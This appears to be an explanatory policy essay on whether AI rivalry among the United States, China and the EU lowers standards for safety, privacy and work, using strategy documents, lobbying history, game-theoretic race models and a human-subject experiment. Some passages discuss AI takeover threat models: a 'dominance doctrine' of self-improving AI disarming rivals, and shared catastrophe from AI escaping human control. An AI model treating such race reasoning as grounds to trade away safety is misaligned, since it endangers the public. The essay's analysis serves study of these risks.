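# Does AI competition between the United States, China and the European Union lower standards for safety, user rights and work?

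## The claim, and what the United States, China and the EU want from AI

The United States, China and the European Union (EU) are the leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI) technology and regulation, and they compete with one another. Many writers argue that this competition pushes all three to accept less safety, weaker rights for users and more AI that replaces workers instead of assisting them, because each fears that stricter rules at home would let a rival take the lead. They add that some of the results may be hard to undo.

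Safety here means preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or action against their operators' intentions. User rights are the legal rights of people whose data AI uses or whom it makes decisions about, chiefly privacy and the right to an explanation. Officials also argue that AI competition lowers standards. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's delegate warned of a "race to the bottom" at the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026.

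### What would count as a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower a standard because the others have lowered theirs or might do so, until all of them have lower standards than they would prefer. Suppose two governments, A and B, must each decide whether to keep a costly safety rule or lower it. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

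| | B keeps the rule | B lowers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A lowers the rule** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Government A gains by lowering the rule, whatever government B does. If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by lowering it and 3 by keeping it. If B lowers the rule, A gets 2 by lowering it and 1 by keeping it. B faces the same choice, so both lower the rule and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 it would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and two governments can end up in one without either being reckless or mistaken.

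The outcome depends on the payoffs, however. If buyers or allies punished whoever cut first, so that the payoff from cutting alone fell from 4 to 2, each government would keep the rule as long as it expected the other to, and the problem would be trust. If they rewarded higher standards strongly enough, governments might compete to raise them, in a race to the top. A government may also not value the standard. An administration that regards a safety rule as red tape would rank the bottom-right cell above the top-left one, and two such governments with lax rules would each have what they wanted.

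A case therefore counts as a race to the bottom only if a standard fell or was held down, foreign rivalry was a cause, and rivals responded by lowering or holding down their own standards. Standards that were held down count because a rule that legislators never passed leaves no visible drop. Rivalry needs separate evidence because standards also fall for domestic reasons, such as company lobbying, compliance costs or the election of a party that dislikes regulation. A politician citing China is not enough evidence, since a foreign rival can be a convenient argument for people who wanted the cut anyway. If one country cuts its standards and the others don't, it has deregulated by itself, and an agreement with its rivals might not restore the rule.

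Two American examples show how hard it is to separate the effects of competition from those of domestic politics. Celine Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*, compares a 58-page White House report of October 2016, in which the phrase "national security" appears five times, mostly in passing, with a 2019 executive order that makes national security a main reason for leading in AI. Between the two, China published a national AI plan and the US presidency changed hands, and Yang leaves open which caused the shift. The cause of the 2025 deregulation is similarly unclear. The Trump administration defended it as a way to win the AI race, but the president had also ordered a general programme of deregulation that January.

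### Three models and four points of comparison

The definition thus depends partly on what each power would prefer. The usual starting point for describing those preferences is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's essay *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, drawn from the 2023 book *Digital Empires*. Bradford calls the American model of digital regulation market-driven. It protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and gives government a small role. The Chinese model is state-driven and uses technology for both economic growth and the Communist Party's control over what citizens communicate. The European model is rights-driven, based on the view that government must intervene to protect fundamental rights and a fair marketplace. The United States exports its model through private companies, China through infrastructure such as 5G networks and data centres, and the EU through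 regulation.

Bradford was writing about the whole digital economy, but the governments' own strategy documents on AI partly support the division, starting with who should be in charge. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, described AI as "a new focus of international competition" in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) and admitted that China lagged behind the developed countries. It set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2030, China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Yet one of the plan's four principles is "Market-Dominant", under which companies choose the technical path and lead on commercial product standards, while the government plans, guides, funds and polices.

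China's current programme, "AI+", is mostly meant to spread the use of AI. In the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the cabinet calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for the Party to lead the effort throughout. In the five-year plan that followed in March 2026, China promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

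How far this amounts to state direction is debatable. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) calls China's approach a hybrid, in which the central government gives guidance while provinces and firms compete hard. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the state a larger role. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project. The paper describes Beijing as welcoming markets where they perform better, but within an economy that is still planned. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Chinese firms compete fiercely, but over goals the state has set.

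The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It says the federal government should create the conditions for "private-sector-led innovation", chiefly by removing rules. The EU also leaves development to companies, but regulates it under a general law, the AI Act of 2024. Its more recent plans focus on competitiveness. Mario Draghi's September 2024 report for the European Commission called for rolling back the AI Act to help European industry, and the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 offers support for everything from infrastructure to applications. CERRE concludes that the EU now gives innovation more weight relative to preventing harm.

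Privacy separates the three more clearly. All three governments profess to value it, but only the EU treats it as a reason for having an AI law. The AI Act's legal basis includes the treaty article that protects personal data. China's 2017 plan lists violations of personal privacy among the problems that AI may cause, and Yang notes that the science ministry's ethical norms of 2021 include privacy among six core values. China's AI+ programme of 2025 doesn't mention privacy, and its passage on data is about producing more data and rewarding those who supply it. The American plan briefly mentions privacy as a condition on scientific datasets and government purchasing.

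The United States, China and the EU have closer stated aims on explainability than Bradford's labels would suggest. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system gave a certain output. The White House concedes that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". It proposes a research programme under the Pentagon's research agency, because military commanders cannot easily rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. China's State Council wants to prevent risks from "black-box" models and to make AI applications "transparent, and trustworthy", and treats this as a security matter. European law requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, and people must be told when they are dealing with an AI. These differences matter for the claim about standards, because rivalry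 could well increase American spending on explainability without helping a person whom an algorithm has refused a loan.

The Chinese documents are most candid about military and surveillance use. The 2017 plan calls for military and civilian researchers to share results and resources with each other. It also presents AI as a way to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" in time to keep society stable. The 2025 programme adds early warning in public security and the identification of information online. The defence publisher Janes reports that the new five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, centred on AI and autonomous systems.

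The American plan is just as direct about the armed forces, which it says must "aggressively adopt" AI if the country is to keep its military pre-eminence. It presents political control of information as a Chinese vice and has a federal centre test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But Bradford recalls that the Snowden disclosures of 2013 exposed extensive American surveillance, often conducted with the help of technology companies. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification, but Chun and colleagues point out that it does not cover military, defence or national security uses. The EU's rights-driven model therefore excludes the area where pressure from rivals is likely to be strongest.

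The US and Chinese governments also say they want AI to help workers. In its AI plan, the White House promises AI that improves lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it", but it also tells the Defense Department to automate its workflows permanently and as quickly as practicable. China's State Council wants AI to create jobs and to do those that are dangerous or hard to fill. If these statements are sincere, a general shift towards replacing workers would leave both governments with a worse outcome than they prefer, as the definition requires. But the statements come from promotional documents and are weak evidence of what either government would give up to make AI help workers.

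### Where the three models no longer fit

CERRE says that Bradford's book "already appears dated", and proposes a different map. One axis is direct state control over AI, which requires a government both willing and able to exert it. The other is private power, which may lie with a few firms or spread across many, and which governments can alter indirectly, for instance through competition law. The combination gives four positions:

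| | Private power dispersed or subordinate to the state | Private power concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state control** | Firms serve as instruments of state policy | The state regulates powerful firms |
| **Weak state control** | Many firms compete, and nobody steers the outcome | A few firms operate largely unchecked |

China sits in the top-left cell. Its companies are very large, but their power counts as dispersed because they have little power against the state. The AI Act alone would put the EU at the top right, but European competition law moves it to the left.

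The United States has changed its position more than once. Under President Biden, the federal government sought more control over AI while suing the big platforms for monopoly. In the first half of 2025, the Trump administration dropped Biden's AI order but continued the lawsuits, apparently relying on competition instead of regulation. CERRE argues that with the Action Plan of July 2025, the administration began to assert influence over the whole industry, from energy and chips to models and standards, and so moved towards China's cell. CERRE sees a resemblance in the means of control, but does not find that the two governments want the same things from AI.

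The plan's text gives only weak support for this. CERRE points out that the plan hardly mentions the leading AI companies except as "industry", and takes this as a sign that the state means to be in charge. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, instead finds "a clear deregulatory stance" in the same document. Both can be right, since a government may impose fewer general rules on companies and still interfere more in what particular companies do.

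Events since CERRE's paper appeared in May 2026 support it better than the plan does, because they are not obviously the actions of a market-driven government. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar foreigners from two new models made by the American company Anthropic, which then shut off access for everyone. The think tank CEPA observes that this turned a days-old voluntary federal review of new models into required oversight.

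The restrictions did not reflect a settled government strategy. The department lifted them less than three weeks later, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile. The restrictions also conflicted with the administration's own aim of getting the world to build on American AI, as Cameron Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*. Sudden intervention in one company's affairs is quite different from the steady subordination of firms that CERRE describes in China.

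The American states do not follow Washington either. California has enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York its RAISE Act, both aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Illinois added its own law in July 2026. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the three laws as one coordinated regime that pulls American regulation towards the EU's. It also questions whether the EU's approach is rights-based, because the AI Act follows the standard template of EU product-safety law despite its language about rights.

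Charles Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the three-way division matters because these powers continue to set the pace for everyone else. That seems a good reason to study the three together, but it does not make each of them a single player with a single row of payoffs, as in the table of A and B. In the United States, for example, the federal government can lower a standard in the same year that California raises it. The comparison below uses federal policy for the United States.

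| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private or public direction** | Private firms lead, with abrupt federal intervention on security grounds | Party and state set the goals; firms compete to meet them | Private firms develop AI under EU law, with growing public support |
| **Privacy** | A condition on datasets and government purchasing | A recognised risk and an ethical norm; absent from the 2025 programme | Part of the AI Act's legal basis |
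| **Explainability** | A research goal, mainly for defence | A security goal | Legal duties on providers |
| **Military or surveillance use** | Rapid military adoption | Shared civilian and military research; AI for public security and social stability | Some surveillance uses banned; military and national security uses outside the AI Act |

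## Whether the three powers are racing

A foreign rival can lower standards at home only if governments or companies are competing with it, or believe they are. People use "AI race" for three contests: companies compete for customers, states compete for economic and military power, and some people expect a contest to be first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. The United States and China clearly take part in the first two, but it is much less clear that China's government has joined the third. The EU is mainly a market and a rule-maker.

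### Three contests

In the commercial contest, American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, while Chinese developers tend to publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Cheap Chinese models threaten both conditions. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American developers' models for 33%, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of the AI supply chain. China's share of the whole market is probably lower, since OpenRouter's users can switch models easily.

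Some rivals are domestic, however. The same analysis uses a concentration index that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly and treats scores above 1,800 as high. The production of frontier models scored about 490 by developer in 2025. By nationality, it scored about 5,539 in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. An American company therefore has many competitors, and may cut a safety test because of a domestic rival rather than a Chinese one.

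Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and finds almost no regulation of either. Second place is still worth having in a contest for power, because a country can use the second-best AI in its factories and its army.

A contest for superintelligence would be different if the theory behind it is right. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this theory the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress accelerates because better AI produces better AI, and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses its AI to design new weapons and defences, until it can disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Anyone who believes this has a reason to accept enormous risks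 to avoid coming second. But the doctrine also assumes that the winner could control its superintelligence, which many researchers doubt.

The EU produces few frontier AI models. Of the 164 in the supply-chain analysis for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, which leaves 17 for the rest of the world. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of big technology companies, describes a European bid to compete at the frontier, including a €20 billion programme for very large computing centres, but finds the sums small compared with American private investment plans. *The Great AI Game*, published by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), calls the game "categorically different" for everyone except the United States and China, because other countries can get AI good enough for their purposes without building frontier models. Even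 if EU developers have no chance of leading, fear of losing investment can still put pressure on regulators to relax their rules.

| Contest | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | Contestant, mostly with closed models | Contestant, mostly with open-weight models | Mainly a market, with few frontier developers |
| **Economic and military power** | Declared contestant | Contestant, with an emphasis on spreading AI through the economy | Rule-maker that wants more capacity of its own |
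| **Superintelligence** | Several companies and some officials, but no consistent federal policy | Some companies, but no clear state programme | Not a contestant so far |

### How close the best models are

A rival many years behind would put little pressure on the leader. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Those figures appear to end in December 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the gap between the countries has probably narrowed, but the two estimates measure slightly different things.

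Recent comparisons also suggest that Chinese models are close to American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

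General scores can hide large differences in particular skills. In July 2026, American and British government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on the hacking ability of Moonshot's model. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot has since released the stronger K3.1 Pro, so that result is out of date. None of these comparisons measures Europe's lag in months, although Epoch's index implies that no European model has led since 2023.

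The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the gap is short because knowledge about AI leaks too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. Their essay for the legal publication Lawfare, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, draws on officials' statements and recent episodes in AI development. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also train models on their rivals' outputs. Anthropic reports that three Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If Arbel and Tokson are right, an American push to develop AI faster would speed up China's development as well.

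They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where success depends on industrial capacity and manufacturing skill that is hard to acquire. They doubt that AI that improves itself would give anyone a lasting lead, because returns tend to diminish and hardware and electricity set limits. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such self-improvement are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

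Arbel and Tokson's best-known point is that AI competition, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. That is a good objection to talk of "winning", but standards can still fall, because two rivals can keep lowering them to compete with each other for years without either winning.

### Official statements and conduct

American officials of both parties describe a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of systems, he said that "speed wins" and that moving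 too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not fully match those of its users.

China's 2030 target fits a contest for power. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said that they are pursuing AGI.

But the American government has not acted as if it expects the first country to build superintelligence to rule the world. As Rendall and colleagues point out, it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, that some people on both sides see a race, but that it does not drive most American policy.

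### How companies used the China argument

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued since 2018 that talk of a race has its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, he and three co-authors trace how the technology industry promoted the story. One of them summarises this history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

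American technology companies began citing competition with China in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors used the same argument to ask for more military spending on AI. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the federal AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*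 (2025) finds similar appeals to global competition in the submissions of Anthropic and Google.

Lobbyists used the argument well beyond AI safety. In *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023), the AI Now Institute examined its use against antitrust and privacy rules and in favour of public funding. A photograph of Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing showed the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper presenting several antitrust bills as threats to national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter with a similar message, and Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce said a proposed federal privacy law could hurt American companies in a "global race with China".

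In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how such arguments reach legislators by coding the statements in six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified ten of the 16 participants as industry representatives. One of the three recurring themes was "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and interests. An Nvidia executive spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Another executive cited Bradford's three models to warn senators against copying China. Leach selected representative quotations and did not count how often each theme came up. The study shows that senators adopted the industry's language, but not that it changed any vote.

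This is good evidence that companies had reasons to promote the idea of a race and did so for years. It is weaker evidence that the race is a fiction, because a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. The companies also disagreed about what the race required. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that China would fall behind, while Nvidia wanted to sell more chips abroad so that the world would depend on American technology.

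### What China says and what it funds

Chinese officials reject the idea of a race with a winner. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that American companies could keep their lead over China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In the same article, Xin Qiang of Fudan University says that the American focus on containing China is pushing safety aside, and that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". A country slightly behind has an obvious interest in that position. The denials are also hard to reconcile with the language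 of China's 2017 plan.

Spending is a better guide than statements to whether the powers are racing. According to Transformer, China's AI+ programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the country's new five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) puts annual private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that the Chinese figure excludes state guidance funds, a major source of the country's AI spending.

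This suggests that China's priority is to use AI across its economy, but it does not show that China would decline to race if it could. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, says it would make little sense for Chinese developers to put everything into computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If scarcity explains their restraint, a larger supply of chips could end it. Published plans would also not reveal a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public".

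### When a false belief has the effects of a race

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race makes precautions less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) had already considered the dangers of both the race narrative and a real race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict.

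In one version of the earlier example, governments A and B would each keep their safety rule as long as they expected the other to do the same. Suppose A wrongly believes that B is about to drop its rule. Keeping the rule alone would give A its worst result, so A drops it. B sees this and drops its own rule for the same reason. A's mistaken belief has led to the outcome A expected.

Arbel and Tokson expect something similar between the United States and China, because each country's investment looks like aggression to the other. There is a little direct evidence of this. The American AI plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance, and Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

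The argument fails if the belief in a race changes nobody's decision, as when a company cites China to oppose a privacy law it would have opposed anyway. It also fails if the rival doesn't respond. AI Now points out that while American lobbyists were warning about unregulated Chinese competitors, China was expanding its data protection law and fining Alibaba and Tencent under its antitrust rules. If that pattern holds, a false belief in Washington would lower standards only in the United States.

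A false belief is also easier to remedy than a real race, because better information about what China is doing could persuade A to keep its rule. In a prisoner's dilemma, accurate information would not change either government's choice.

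## How rivalry can lower safety in formal models

Governments A and B could only keep a safety rule or lower it, but the competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) choose how much safety to give up. These competitors are development teams, but a team can also stand for a country. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and much of the later theory of AI races builds on it.

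### The leader's safety depends on its lead

In one model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk, because the other teams never finish their AI.

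A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds a working AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the strongest is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If its safety is s, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety below s − Δ, which gives the second team a payoff of just under s − Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

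s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. A level above Δ/e would provoke the second team into overtaking it, and a level below Δ/e would add risk without any benefit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. At that level of enmity, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, and its payoff would be no more than the 0.3 it already gets by losing. This is still a race to the bottom, because both teams would prefer a rule that forced everyone to be completely safe. Under that rule, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the second team's from 0.3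 to 0.5.

A lead of 0.3 means the leader's head start equals 30% of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all saved a year, this lead would be about three and a half months. Nobody has measured how much time real developers would save, so Epoch AI's estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models, which are in months, cannot be converted into a lead for the formula.

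### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they shrink the best team's average lead over the second best, and a smaller lead means less safety. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, that lead averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

More surprisingly, information also adds to the danger. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

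| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can cut its safety slightly to improve its chance of winning, but it runs a higher risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. That extra risk is a strong deterrent with two teams, because each expects to win half the time, but a weaker one with five, because each expects to win only a fifth of the time. When everyone's capability is public, a team that is close behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it in front.

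There are exceptions to both results. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information. Results on information also differ between models. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) report in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that in an earlier model by two of them and a colleague, revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. The theory therefore gives no general reason for the United States and China to hide their progress from each other.

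### When unsafe development spreads by imitation

Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams calculate perfectly and make one decision. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race with many rounds, in which players copy the strategies of those doing better. In each round, a player develops AI safely or unsafely. Safe development costs extra. Unsafe development is v times as fast but risks a setback that wipes out the player's gains. The probability of a setback is p for a player who always develops unsafely, and half that for one who does so half the time. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

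In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If everyone is unsafe, the players reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would all be better off if everyone were safe when v(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/v.

Players can still end up unsafe above that level. An unsafe player beats safe ones and shares the prize with other unsafe ones. Against a population that is half safe and half unsafe, it can expect three-quarters of the prize, while a safe player can expect a quarter. Unsafe development is also v times as fast, so before setbacks it pays 3v times as much. It spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

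| Probability of a setback | Better for the players as a group | What players end up choosing |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.33** | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **0.33 to 0.78** | Safe | Unsafe |
| **Above 0.78** | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle row is a race to the bottom. In the top row, players compete without precautions and get the result they prefer, so a safety rule would make them worse off. Han and colleagues find much the same when a setback also hits the other players. In both cases, the calculation leaves out people outside the race.

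In a long race, the benefits of each round outweigh the distant prize, so safe strategies win at much lower levels of risk than in a short one. Players sometimes choose safety even when they would all gain from taking more risks. Arbel and Tokson's point that AI competition has no finish line therefore matters, because a prize that seems close puts far more pressure on standards than a distant one.

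### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game. The players were paid research participants recruited through the website Prolific, not AI developers or officials. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished.

Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, but risked a setback that would make them lose everything. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen the unsafe move, and half that for one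 who had chosen it half the time.

If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, the game would have a simple structure. It lasts nine rounds on average, so these would be a player's expected points when the maximum risk is p:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

An outcome is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players being safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which holds when the maximum risk is at least about 0.515. Both being unsafe is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds when the maximum risk is at most about 0.921. Between these thresholds both outcomes are equilibria, and each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

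Real players can also react to each other, and the thresholds then no longer hold. Always playing safely, whatever others do, is never an equilibrium in the groups tested when players can react, because a rival can play unsafely in the first round, play safely from then on, and win by half a step at little risk.

After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict how safely they played.

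The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would be unsafe. The odds roughly doubled if the rival had just been unsafe. This is close to the third part of the definition of a race to the bottom, that rivals answer in kind. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one move caused the next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, the player who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe move next. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another that left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the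 unsafe behaviour was due to competition.

### Why newer models disagree about catastrophe

A player in the experiment could avoid the setback by losing, but losing a real AI race would not protect the loser from an AI that escaped human control. Theorists disagree about whether the threat of such a shared catastrophe would deter anyone from racing.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it would not, however large the catastrophe. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe, and is worth V to the player who deployed it first. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

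- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A player loses the same amount in a catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which option is better. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. If the AI has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 1 to deploy, a player will deploy it once it is worth more than 2. But deploying it has a positive expected value only above 12 if the loss from a catastrophe is 10, and only above 102 if the loss is 100. Tan calls the range between 2 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", which widens as the loss from a catastrophe grows.

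Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have another reason to hurry, because they expect their own deployment to be less likely than a rival's to end in catastrophe. The worse the catastrophe would be, the more this difference matters to them, so the people who worry most about AI could race hardest.

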